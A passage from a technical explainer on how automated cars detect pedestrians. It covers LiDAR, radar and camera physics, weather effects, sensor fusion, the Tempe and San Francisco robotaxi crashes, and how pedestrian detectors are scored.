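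Radars also differ in antenna layout, chirp and internal processing, so a network trained on data from one radar model may have learned patterns specific to that radar. A carmaker that changes its radar supplier should repeat its pedestrian tests, just as it should after moving a camera to a taller vehicle.

### Distance from laser pulses

A LiDAR sends out a pulse of near-infrared laser light a few nanoseconds long and times its echo. If the echo takes a time t, the distance is

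d = c·t/2

A LiDAR pulse returns from an object 50 m away after 333 nanoseconds, and each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. The LiDAR then measures in a slightly different direction. Some models spin a stack of lasers through a full circle, while others use a moving mirror to sweep beams across the view ahead. The measurements form a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. If the LiDAR makes ten sweeps a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m during each sweep, so the software has to correct every point for the car's motion.

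How well a LiDAR can show a person depends on the spacing between its beams. At a distance R, beams separated by a small angle δ (in radians) land R·δ apart. An upright person of height H and width W therefore returns about

N = H·W/(R·δ)²

points. At a spacing of 0.1 degrees, the beams land 8.7 cm apart at 50 m. An adult 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 110 points there and 28 at 100 m. A child 1.2 m tall and 0.35 m wide returns about 55 and 14. These are slight overestimates, since a person does not fill a rectangle.

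Many LiDARs are coarser. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a dataset of driving scenes in fog, uses a simulated LiDAR with 64 lasers and points roughly 0.35 to 0.4 degrees apart. It would return about 8 points from the adult at 50 m and 2 at 100 m. A cloud of 110 points can show a head and legs, but 2 points could equally come from a signpost. LiDAR can therefore detect something standing in the road well before it can show what it is. In the Tempe crash, the software first classified the LiDAR's detection of the woman as unknown.

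LiDAR distinguishes the person from the parked car beside them much better than radar does because its measurement points are so closely spaced. The two appear as separate shapes in the point cloud, whether or not either moves. Most LiDARs do not measure speed directly, so the software calculates it by comparing successive scans. Some newer models vary the frequency of their light, much as a radar varies its radio frequency, and obtain speed from the Doppler shift.

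LiDAR manufacturers mostly choose a wavelength near 905 nm or 1550 nm. At 905 nm they can use inexpensive silicon detectors, but the eye focuses this light onto the retina, so safety rules limit the strength of the pulses. The front of the eye absorbs most light at 1550 nm before it reaches the retina, so the pulses can be much stronger and the range longer. However, silicon does not detect this wavelength, and the alternatives cost more. According to the review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, rain weakens light at both wavelengths, and fog weakens it far more.

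Dark clothing shortens a LiDAR's range because it returns less light. Manufacturers often specify range for a target that reflects 10 percent of the light. The echo's strength is proportional to the target's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance, so in clear air the maximum range varies with the square root of the reflectivity. A LiDAR rated at 220 m on a 10 percent target would reach about 156 m on a coat that reflects 5 percent and 98 m on one that reflects 2 percent. Both distances exceed the 76 m that a car needs at 72 km/h on a slippery road, but the rating may require only three points on the target, which is too few to recognise a person. The range also depends on reflectivity at the laser's wavelength. Some fabrics that look black reflect near-infrared light well, so a tester cannot choose the worst coat by eye.

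### Fog, rain, spray and dirt

Fog droplets are about 1 to 40 micrometres across, as Panwar and colleagues explain. They are far smaller than a radar's 4 mm waves, which pass with almost no loss. LiDAR light has a wavelength of about 1 micrometre, and the droplets scatter it strongly. Since the light has to cross the fog twice, the echo from a distance R shrinks by a factor of

exp(−2·α·R)

The extinction coefficient α describes how dense the fog is. It is about 3/V, where V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent. With a visibility of 50 m, a LiDAR echo from 20 m away keeps 9 percent of its strength, and one from 50 m keeps 0.25 percent. Fog close to the sensor also reflects light back, and this reflection can be stronger than the echo from a person behind the fog.

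Measurements confirm that the loss is severe. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports tests in which LiDAR returned no points from beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m. A car doing 50 km/h on a dry road needs all of that 20 m to stop, so it would have to slow down. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a vehicle with two roof-mounted LiDARs through even denser artificial fog and estimated a maximum detection range of 17 to 19 m. The paper states a contrast threshold of 5 percent, but the constant in its formula corresponds to 2 percent. Using 5 percent would reduce the estimate to about 14 m. A car doing 50 km/h could not stop within either distance.

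Some of this loss comes from the way LiDARs process their signals. Most report only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction and discard the rest. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) used an experimental LiDAR that records the whole returning signal to scan cars 10 to 20 m away through patches of artificial fog. In the densest fog, an object's echo was among the three strongest in only 34.9 percent of the directions that contained one. Software that works on the whole signal might recover some of the remaining echoes. A pedestrian covers far fewer directions than a car, so the same percentage would leave far fewer echoes from which to recognise a person.

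Rain affects both sensors, but radar less than LiDAR. Engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB), and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the signal. In heavy rain of 25 mm per hour, 77 GHz radar loses about 10 dB per kilometre and 905 nm LiDAR loses 35 dB per kilometre, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). The signal travels 100 m to reach a person 50 m away and return, so the radar echo would lose about a fifth of its strength and the LiDAR echo more than half. In controlled tests that *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites, rain of 45 mm per hour shortened the distance at which LiDAR could recognise objects by about 30 percent and removed 45 percent of the points.

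*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports the best outdoor measurements, which were made on fixed targets at a British test site in natural weather over more than two years. On a day with heavy rain, the radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by about 0.16 dB for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At 25 mm per hour this amounts to 11 dB per kilometre, close to the survey's figure. In a burst of more than 100 mm per hour, with some hail, the echo fell by 20 dB, to a hundredth of its strength, and the target almost disappeared. The radar targets were reflectors, which return strong echoes, so a pedestrian at the same distance would disappear in lighter rain, although the pedestrians a car must brake for in town are much closer.

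Raindrops also reflect radar signals. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes tests in which they produced false detections up to about 5 m away in light rain and 11 m in heavy rain. Software that discards all detections within that range would also discard those of a person standing in front of the bumper.

Water on a sensor can affect its measurements more than water in the air. During one fog at the British site, visibility stayed roughly constant for hours while the radar echoes grew steadily weaker. Smith and colleagues attribute this to droplets collecting on the radar and its targets. Fog in the air does not affect radar, as is commonly claimed, but the water it leaves on a car can. After heavy rain, all three kinds of sensor took time to recover. It is therefore difficult to define an ODD by rainfall or visibility alone. A rule that permits driving below 10 mm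 of rain per hour, for example, would allow a car to set off with wet sensors just after a storm. Smith and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must also assess how well its sensors are working.

There is less evidence on spray from other vehicles. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a 1998 radar test in which most droplets were too small to return an echo or hide a target, but they caution that the result depends on the tyres, the vehicle and the amount of water on the road. Spray affects LiDAR more, because a dense cloud can look like a solid object or hide one. Waymo says it redesigned its newest LiDAR partly to penetrate heavy spray on freeways, but gives no measurements.

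Dirt affects radar least because radar waves pass through plastic and most paint, so the sensor can sit behind a bumper. A layer of ice also has little effect, though a film of water can distort the beam. Cameras and LiDARs need a clean window. Wipers, heaters and water-repellent coatings help, but Smith and colleagues warn that cleaning can wear down the surface.

### The sensors compared

The table compares typical sensors in good working order. The radar column is based on a 1 GHz sweep and a 10 cm array, and the LiDAR column is based on a beam spacing of 0.1 degrees.

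| | Camera | Radar | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Inferred, with typical errors of 2 to 3 m within 50 m | Measured; separates objects 15 cm apart | Measured to within centimetres |
| Speed | Inferred from several images | Measured directly, but only along the line of sight | Inferred from several sweeps in most models |
| Fine angle | About 0.02° per pixel | About 2° | 0.1° |
| Recognising what an object is | Good: shape, colour and texture | Poor, though a walker's limbs help | Fair at short range, poor with few points |
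| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lights | No effect | No effect |
| Glare | Can wipe out part of the image | No effect | Direct sun adds noise |
| Fog, visibility 50 m | 5% of contrast left at 50 m | Little loss in the air, more if the sensor is wet | No points beyond 20 m in tests |
| Cost | Low | Low | Highest, but falling |

Radar and LiDAR make up for a camera's weaknesses in different conditions. On a clear, dark night, LiDAR helps most with detecting pedestrians because it gives both an exact distance and a recognisable shape. In thick fog, LiDAR loses much of that advantage, and radar is the only one of the three sensors with useful range. But radar is the worst at distinguishing a person from nearby people or objects. *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a review, identifies this as radar's main drawback in crowds and notes that designers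 therefore usually combine it with cameras.

The cost difference between radar and LiDAR is shrinking. Quintanilla and colleagues say radar costs a fraction of what LiDAR does, though their employer sells radar chips. Waymo reported in February 2026 that LiDAR had become significantly cheaper over five years as carmakers began fitting it to consumer cars, and that radar chips had become cheaper too. Besides the sensor itself, carmakers have to pay for mounting, cleaning, calibration and computing power.

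A thermal camera can also detect pedestrians in darkness. It records the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no light source and headlights do not dazzle it. A person's face and hands stand out clearly against the road on a cold night, but on a warm evening, sun-heated asphalt may be as warm as skin, and a thick coat may be barely warmer than the air. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera cannot sit behind the windscreen, where wipers would keep its view clear. Like an ordinary camera, it has to infer distance. A night test with pedestrians is therefore weak evidence of its value unless the test covers both warm and cold nights and compares the thermal camera with an ordinary camera using the car's headlights.

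## Combining sensors and resolving disagreement

In a car with a camera, a radar and a LiDAR, each sensor provides partial information about the pedestrians it detects. Fusion combines this information into one estimate of where each pedestrian is and how they are moving. There are three kinds of fusion, which differ in the stage at which they combine the data. Early fusion combines the measurements themselves. Middle fusion first passes each sensor's data through its own neural network and combines the resulting features. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and combines the resulting lists of objects.

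### One pedestrian, three kinds of fusion

Every kind of fusion needs calibration, which means knowing exactly where each sensor sits on the car and which way it points. For an adult walking 40 m ahead, who is only about 50 cm wide, an error of half a degree in the software's figure for the LiDAR's angle shifts the LiDAR points 35 cm to one side.

The measurements also come from different moments. A LiDAR that makes ten sweeps a second may have measured the person up to a tenth of a second before the camera's latest image. The software can correct for the car's own movement, which it measures, but it needs the person's speed to correct for theirs. Without this correction, the error is up to 14 cm for someone walking at 1.4 m/s and up to half a metre for a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s.

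In early fusion, the software projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and assigns it the colour at that position. A single detector then processes the coloured points. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, about 170 points return from this person, carrying the colours of their coat and face. With the half-degree calibration error, about 70 percent of those points would carry the colour of whatever is behind or beside the person.

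*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes BEVFusion, a well-known example of middle fusion. A pixel does not record distance, so the camera network estimates how likely a pedestrian is to be at each of a series of distances. It then spreads the pedestrian's image features along the line of sight, weighted by those likelihoods. For a pedestrian 40 m away, they might spread from 37 to 43 m, while the LiDAR network puts its features at 40 m. The software stacks both sets of features on one bird's-eye grid. Further layers then mix neighbouring cells, which can absorb small misalignments, and output a box.

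Late fusion starts from finished detections. Say the camera's detector places the person 42 m ahead with a typical error σ of 3 m, and the radar's places them 40 m ahead with an error of 0.2 m. The software must first decide whether this is one person or two. A common test divides the difference by the combined uncertainty:

D = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here D is 0.67, well under a typical limit of 3, so the software matches them. The software treats two people as one if it makes a wrong match, and one person as two if it misses a correct one.

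The software then averages the two positions, giving each a weight of 1/σ²:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The combined distance is 40.0 m, which comes almost entirely from the radar. The camera is more accurate sideways. If it measures the person at 1.0 ± 0.1 m to the right and the radar measures 1.5 ± 0.7 m, the combined estimate is 1.01 m. Together the two sensors locate the person to within about 20 cm in both directions, which neither could do alone.

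The same formula updates a track over time. The software predicts where the person should be and treats the prediction as one more measurement with its own uncertainty. *ModTrack* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to follow people seen by up to seven cameras. If a camera drops out, the software omits that camera's term and needs no retraining. But with only three cameras left, the system's ability to keep people's identities apart varied widely depending on which three remained.

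Late fusion lets safety engineers count each detector's misses separately, but each detector discards weak evidence before the fusion step can combine it. If a half-hidden person scores 0.3 with the camera and 0.3 with the LiDAR, and both thresholds are 0.5, both detectors miss the person. Early or middle fusion might have combined the weak evidence from the two sensors.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms, averaged over object classes. A LiDAR detector alone scored 65.5, and late fusion with a camera scored 66.7. Four networks that combine the sensors' features earlier scored higher, between 67.3 and 72.1.

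### Complementary and redundant sensors

Sensors are complementary if each supplies information the other lacks, and redundant if each could do the job alone. The camera and radar in the example are complementary, since one supplies the direction and the other the distance. Waymo describes its cameras, LiDAR and radar as both, which can be true only for a particular task in particular conditions. On a clear day, a camera and a LiDAR can each detect someone standing in the lane 20 m ahead. On an unlit road beyond the reach of the headlights, only the LiDAR can detect them, so the car has no redundancy there.

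Cao and colleagues measured how often cameras and LiDAR detect the same objects. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore, and recorded which of them found each labelled object.

| Found by | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Camera only | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| LiDAR only | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 37.1% | 23.0% |

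The sensors were redundant for little more than a quarter of the pedestrians. Pedestrians were also more than twice as likely as cars to be visible only to the camera, because a small body returns few laser points. Across all classes, camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m. Engineers usually assume LiDAR is the stronger sensor at this range, which is also where a car in town has to brake.

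The 37 percent is not the share of people such a car would hit, because the labels include people who are far away or largely hidden, and a detector got credit only if it placed its box accurately. For a box 0.6 m deep, a distance error of 0.32 m turns a detection into a miss, a tolerance that is difficult for cameras to meet. Within 10 m, both detectors missed 5.2 percent of objects across all classes. The split also depends on the software. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera detected fell from 13.7 to 6.4 percent.

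### Either sensor, or both

When one sensor detects a person and the other does not, the car still has to brake or carry on. The two simplest rules are to brake if either sensor detects a person and to brake only if both do.

Let the first sensor miss one person in 10,000 encounters and the second one in 1,000, and assume that their misses are independent. If either may trigger braking, the car misses a person only when both sensors do, so the probabilities multiply:

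p₁ · p₂ = 1/10,000 · 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

If both must detect the person, a miss by either is enough, and the probabilities add, less the tiny overlap:

p₁ + p₂ − p₁·p₂ ≈ 1 in 909

That is slightly worse than the poorer sensor alone.

The two rules have the opposite effect on false alarms. Suppose the first sensor produces one false alarm every ten hours and the second produces one every hour, each lasting half a second. Under the "either" rule, the car brakes unnecessarily 1.1 times an hour. Under the "both" rule, it does so only when two false alarms overlap, which would happen about once in 36,000 hours if they too were independent.

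| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 hours |
| Second sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 an hour |
| Either may trigger braking | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 an hour |
| Both must detect | 1 in 909 | 1 in 36,000 hours |

The figure of 1 in 10 million holds only if the sensors fail independently, and often they do not. In the nuScenes data, 37 percent of pedestrians were missed by both sensors, compared with the 29 percent expected if misses were independent. Requiring both detectors to find a person would have raised the share of pedestrians missed to 72 percent.

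*Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) shows a benefit and a drawback of the "either" rule. Its tracker keeps following a person when one sensor loses them, and its miss rate was about 0.3 percent even when several objects stood close together near the radar. But in another scene the radar detected an object that did not exist, and the fused tracker tracked it as a person. This difficulty underlies the claim by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that conflicting sensors make a car less safe.

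A third sensor eases the trade-off. If three independent sensors each miss one person in 1,000 and the car brakes when any two detect someone, it misses about three people in a million, and a false alarm from one sensor does not make it brake. A designer can also vary the response, so that one sensor is enough for gentle braking while an emergency stop needs two. Gentle braking does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the car more time to respond if it is real.

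### Weighing the evidence

Voting treats every detection as equally convincing. Probabilistic fusion instead asks how much more often a given signal occurs when a person is there than when nobody is. That ratio, the likelihood ratio L, multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before · L₁ · L₂

Suppose the odds that someone is standing at a particular spot are 1 to 1,000. A faint shape in the camera image is 200 times more common when a person is there than when no one is, and a weak radar echo is 20 times more common. The shape alone raises the probability to 17 percent, and the echo alone raises it to 2 percent. Together they make the odds 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A car using either voting rule with a threshold of 50 percent applied to each sensor would ignore this person.

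The absence of a signal is also evidence, and its weight depends on the conditions. On a clear day, a LiDAR almost never misses an adult 20 m away. If it misses one in 1,000, an empty patch in its point cloud has a likelihood ratio of about 0.001 and rightly outweighs a faint shape in the image. In fog thick enough for the LiDAR to miss nine people out of ten, the ratio is 0.9, and the empty patch is almost no evidence that nobody is there. Software that keeps using the clear-weather ratio in fog will reject correct camera detections.

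In practice, engineers seldom know these ratios, so they train a neural network to learn the weights from examples. Simple middle fusion stacks or adds the features. *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) points out that this implicitly assumes the sensors are about equally reliable. Other designs estimate each sensor's reliability during operation. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) presents one that shifts weight to the camera when LiDAR data disappear.

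Cao and colleagues object that nobody can inspect such learned weights before the car is on the road. They propose a map of how often each sensor has found objects at a given distance, direction and density of laser points. The network uses the map to adjust the weights, and an engineer can check it cell by cell. Adding the map raised the mAP of four existing networks by only 0.1 to 1.3 points. The map also leaves out lighting and weather, so it cannot be used to reduce the weight given to cameras at night. Even so, the map is a better basis for a safety argument than weights that nobody can inspect.

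### How a network comes to lean on one sensor

Training adjusts the network to perform well on the training data. If one sensor is nearly always informative in that data, training does little to prepare the network to work without it.

Adding a sensor can make a detector miss a person whom a camera alone would have detected. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) found an example in networks that combine ordinary colour images with thermal ones. People almost always show up in the thermal images of the usual training datasets, so the networks had learned that no thermal signal means no person. They missed a firefighter who was plainly visible in colour, as if they had been programmed to require both sensors to detect a person.

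Taking a sensor away can reveal such dependence. Kumar and colleagues did this with BEVFusion on the 6,019 validation samples of nuScenes, without retraining the network. To imitate a dirty or fogged lens, they blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns of dirt recorded on real cars. To imitate bad weather for the LiDAR, they deleted points at random. The table gives mAP over all classes.

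| Detector | Clean data | Camera partly covered | LiDAR heavily thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Fused | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The fused detector depends mostly on LiDAR. Covering the camera lowers its mAP by less than 3 points, while thinning the LiDAR data lowers it by more than 18. Some of this dependence is reasonable, because mAP on nuScenes rewards accurate positions, which LiDAR supplies. The fused detector also beat both single-sensor detectors when its LiDAR data was thinned, so the camera did contribute.

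The experiment is weaker evidence about pedestrian detection than it appears. Kumar and colleagues do not report these scores by class, and losing points harms the detection of people more than that of cars. Deleting points at random also leaves some at every distance, whereas real fog can remove all points beyond 20 m.

*MambaFusion* (2026) went further and removed a sensor completely, after training its network with sensors randomly switched off 15 percent of the time. The system kept 85 percent of its normal mAP without cameras and 67 percent without LiDAR. The paper concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but an average score cannot support that, because it does not show whether the losses involved distant traffic cones or people at a crossing. Only a count of the pedestrians missed within braking distance would show that.

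Networks that combine cameras with radar tend to rely more on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that deleting up to 70 percent of the radar points left object detection practically unchanged. The paper interprets this as robustness against an attacker who interferes with the radar. The remaining points may have been enough, or the radar may have been adding very little, in which case it could not take over from a dazzled camera. Blanking the camera and counting the people the radar still detects would distinguish between these explanations.

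A sensor that delivers bad data can do more harm than one that delivers none, because the software can easily detect missing data. Middle fusion mixes features from the faulty sensor with those from the working ones. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) proposes a network with separate paths for different combinations of sensors, so that bad data from one sensor need not corrupt the features from the others. This restores some of the independence between sensors that late fusion provides.

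There is little public evidence that fusion greatly improves pedestrian detection in ordinary conditions. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) compared the leading methods on the KITTI dataset and found that fusion clearly helped with vehicles but only marginally with pedestrians. KITTI contains no night driving, so it leaves out the conditions in which most pedestrians die. In the Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo said that visibility was far better with cameras, radar and LiDAR together than with any of them removed. Waymo has the data to judge this, but it published no figures, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because its robotaxis use all three.

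### Tempe: a fused system that kept starting again

The Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 had cameras, radar and LiDAR. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software that fused their data gave some sensors priority over others for tracking and gave recent detections priority over older ones.

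The radar detected the pedestrian first, 5.6 seconds before impact, and estimated her speed. When the LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software did not link the two detections and treated her as a new object with no history and no known speed. It then lost her history again each time it reclassified her. Someone walking at an ordinary pace moves more than 5 m sideways in four seconds, and a LiDAR measures position to within centimetres, so the data would have been ample to show that she was crossing if the software had kept them.

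At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary, so it planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later she was blocking that path. The software detected an emergency only at that point.

In the recording from the car's forward camera, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car was some 40 m away and needed 37 m to stop. Radar and LiDAR had detected her more than three seconds earlier.

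The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which used a camera and a radar and might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

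Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the true figure may be lower, but the result is still a good argument for an independent channel that can brake alone. Uber's three kinds of sensor all fed one piece of software, and a flaw in that software made all three ineffective. Volvo's system had fewer sensors but did not share the flaw. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available while its own software was driving, and the NTSB judged that this added a layer of redundancy.

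### San Francisco: a pedestrian out of view

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to analyze the crash, and filed the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

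Until the other car hit the woman, the taxi's software tracked her correctly and classified her as a pedestrian. It also predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it compared each path only with the taxi's own and did not check whether the two would meet. After the first impact, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It braked for an unidentified object occupying the road 0.25 seconds before the taxi hit her. Braking for an unidentified object was an improvement on Uber's design, which could predict little about an object before classifying it. But the taxi braked too late to make a difference and struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

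Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, but its own figures suggest that it could have. That collision happened 2.9 seconds before the taxi reached her, when the taxi was about 23 m away and travelling at 17.6 mph. From that speed, a car with a delay of 0.4 seconds stops in about 8 m on a dry road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the software should have treated a pedestrian stranded in traffic as a warning and acted on it. If it had waited until she landed in the taxi's lane, it would have had to brake at that instant to avoid her, 0.78 seconds before impact, with no time left for recognition.

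The dragging had a different cause. The software chose its response to a collision based on where the tracked object had been just before impact. By then the car's own body hid most of the woman from the LiDAR, which could detect only a raised leg to one side, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact. Because of an error in its map, it did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

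A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Better classification would not have prevented the dragging, because the software treated every unidentified object as a possible pedestrian when it chose its response. Preventing it required knowing her position. The software based its decision on another sensor's partial view, although the camera's view was usable.

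The car eventually stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software registered a fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 systems. By the time it filed the report, Cruise had updated its supervised test cars to remain stationary after such an impact, and it promised to update the driverless cars before they returned to service.

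Koopman would go further and require a remote operator's approval before a car moves again when it has probably hit someone and then lost track of them. The likelihood ratio supports this. A car's LiDAR cannot see underneath it, so finding nobody there is about as likely with a person present as without, and should leave the odds that someone is there unchanged. The taxi's last good evidence was of a pedestrian directly in front of it.

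## What counts as a missed pedestrian

In the last seconds before the Cruise taxi hit the woman in San Francisco, its software classified and tracked her only intermittently. Most published figures for pedestrian detectors come from tests on single images, which would have counted her as detected in some images and missed in others. A safety engineer who uses these figures has to know what the tests count as a miss.

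### How researchers score a detector

A researcher starts with images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person. A scoring program takes the detector's boxes in order of confidence and matches each one to the labelled person it overlaps best, usually requiring an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. A labelled person without a match is a miss, and a box without a match is a false alarm. This gives two figures:

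miss rate = missed people / labelled people

false positives per image (FPPI) = false alarms / images

A detector's miss rate depends on its confidence threshold, and means very little unless the threshold is also reported. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. ALFNet missed 7 percent of the pedestrians when the researchers kept every box, 44 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 61 percent at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose only from 1 to 11 percent over the same range.

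The usual summary figure is the log-average miss rate (LAMR), which *SecMLOps* (2026) still describes as the most popular measure for pedestrian detection. The researcher takes nine values of FPPI, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. For each value, they find the threshold that comes closest to it without exceeding it, and record the miss rate MR at that threshold. The LAMR is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

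LAMR = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

A car runs its detector at one threshold, and the average can hide the miss rate at that threshold. Suppose detector A misses 10 percent of people at all nine points. Detector B misses 20 percent at the four points with the fewest false alarms, 10 percent at the middle point and 5 percent at the other four. Both have a LAMR of exactly 10 percent, but a car operating at one of the four points with the fewest false alarms would miss twice as many people with B as with A.

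All nine points also allow far more false alarms than a car could brake for. At 30 images a second, even an FPPI of 0.01 means 18 false alarms a minute. Tracking software can remove many of them, but the LAMR does not measure how well it does so.

### Who is in the "reasonable" subset

Most researchers report the LAMR on CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) labelled about 35,000 people in these images. The headline score covers only the "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with at most 35 percent of the body hidden, a little over half of the labelled pedestrians. The scoring program ignores everyone else, so finding or missing them does not change a detector's score.

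The exclusions make a large difference. According to Feifel and colleagues, published detectors that score between 8.7 and 11 percent on the reasonable subset score between 33 and 53 percent on people who are less than 65 percent visible. F2DNet and APD score almost the same on the reasonable subset, at 8.7 and 8.8 percent, but they score 33 and 47 percent on the less visible group.

The rule can also exclude a person in full view. The annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the feet, and software turned it into a full-body box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. The visible share is the area of the tightest box around the visible pixels, divided by the area of the full-body box. For a person 1.7 m tall, the full-body box corresponds to a width of 70 cm. Someone standing side-on with their legs together may be only 30 cm wide, so they count as 43 percent visible even if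 nothing is in front of them, and the reasonable subset excludes them. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which the subset omits a person standing directly in front of the car.

People in this posture are also harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found higher miss rates for pedestrians seen from the side and for those with their legs parallel. A person seen from the side is often crossing the road, so the subset probably leaves out some of the pedestrians it is most important to detect.

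### Sorting people by whether the car must brake

Feifel and colleagues propose a different way of sorting people, using the images' pixel labels, which record what each pixel shows and which person it belongs to. If much of a person is hidden, they go into one of three categories: environmental occlusion (by objects such as a car or a hedge, or by the edge of the image), crowd occlusion (by other people) or ambiguous occlusion (by both). Everyone else is clearly visible, and counts as foreground if at least 190 pixels tall and as background if smaller.

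The 190-pixel limit comes from the stopping distance of a car doing 30 km/h on a slippery road. The formula gives about 15 m, which Feifel and colleagues round up to 16 m. They add a 2 m margin and the 4 m from the car's rear axle to its front, for a total of 22 m. At that distance a person 1.7 m tall is about 190 pixels tall in these images.

The limit therefore suits adults and slow cars. A 1.2 m child reaches a height of 190 pixels only at 15.5 m from the camera. At 50 km/h, with the same margins, the car needs 44 m, and at that distance an adult is only 95 pixels tall. An assessor who adopts the method should recalculate the limit for the car's top speed and the smallest person it must protect.

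Feifel and colleagues also divide false alarms into three kinds. A scale error is a box centred on a person but of the wrong size. A localisation error is a box that overlaps a person too little to match. A ghost detection is unrelated to any labelled person. They consider ghosts the most disruptive, because the other two occur where there is a person. That is a good reason to treat ghosts separately when counting unnecessary braking, but a scale error can still cause harm in a car that judges distance from the height of the box.

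The filtered miss rate is the miss rate within one category P:

MR_P = missed people in P / all people in P

Averaging it over the nine thresholds gives a filtered LAMR. In a second version, ghost detections alone determine the nine thresholds.

To see how much this changes the results, Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. The table gives each design's average as a percentage.

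| Network | Standard LAMR, reasonable subset | Filtered, background | Filtered, foreground | Filtered, foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The standard score closely follows the background score, because small, distant people dominate the reasonable subset. It matches the foreground score much less closely. The design with the worst standard score ranks second in the last column, and the design with the second-best standard score ranks lowest there. Many of the confidence intervals for the foreground overlap, so the experiment is stronger evidence against relying on the standard score than for any new ranking of the designs.

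Feifel and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest of the 348 people in the foreground. Of the 44 detectors, 37 missed nobody and seven missed one person each. But at these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image, or about 14 a second at 30 images a second. The threshold varied widely between training runs of the same design, so a developer must set it again after each retraining. Feifel and colleagues chose each threshold using the same 348 people on whom they counted misses, so results on new people would probably be worse.

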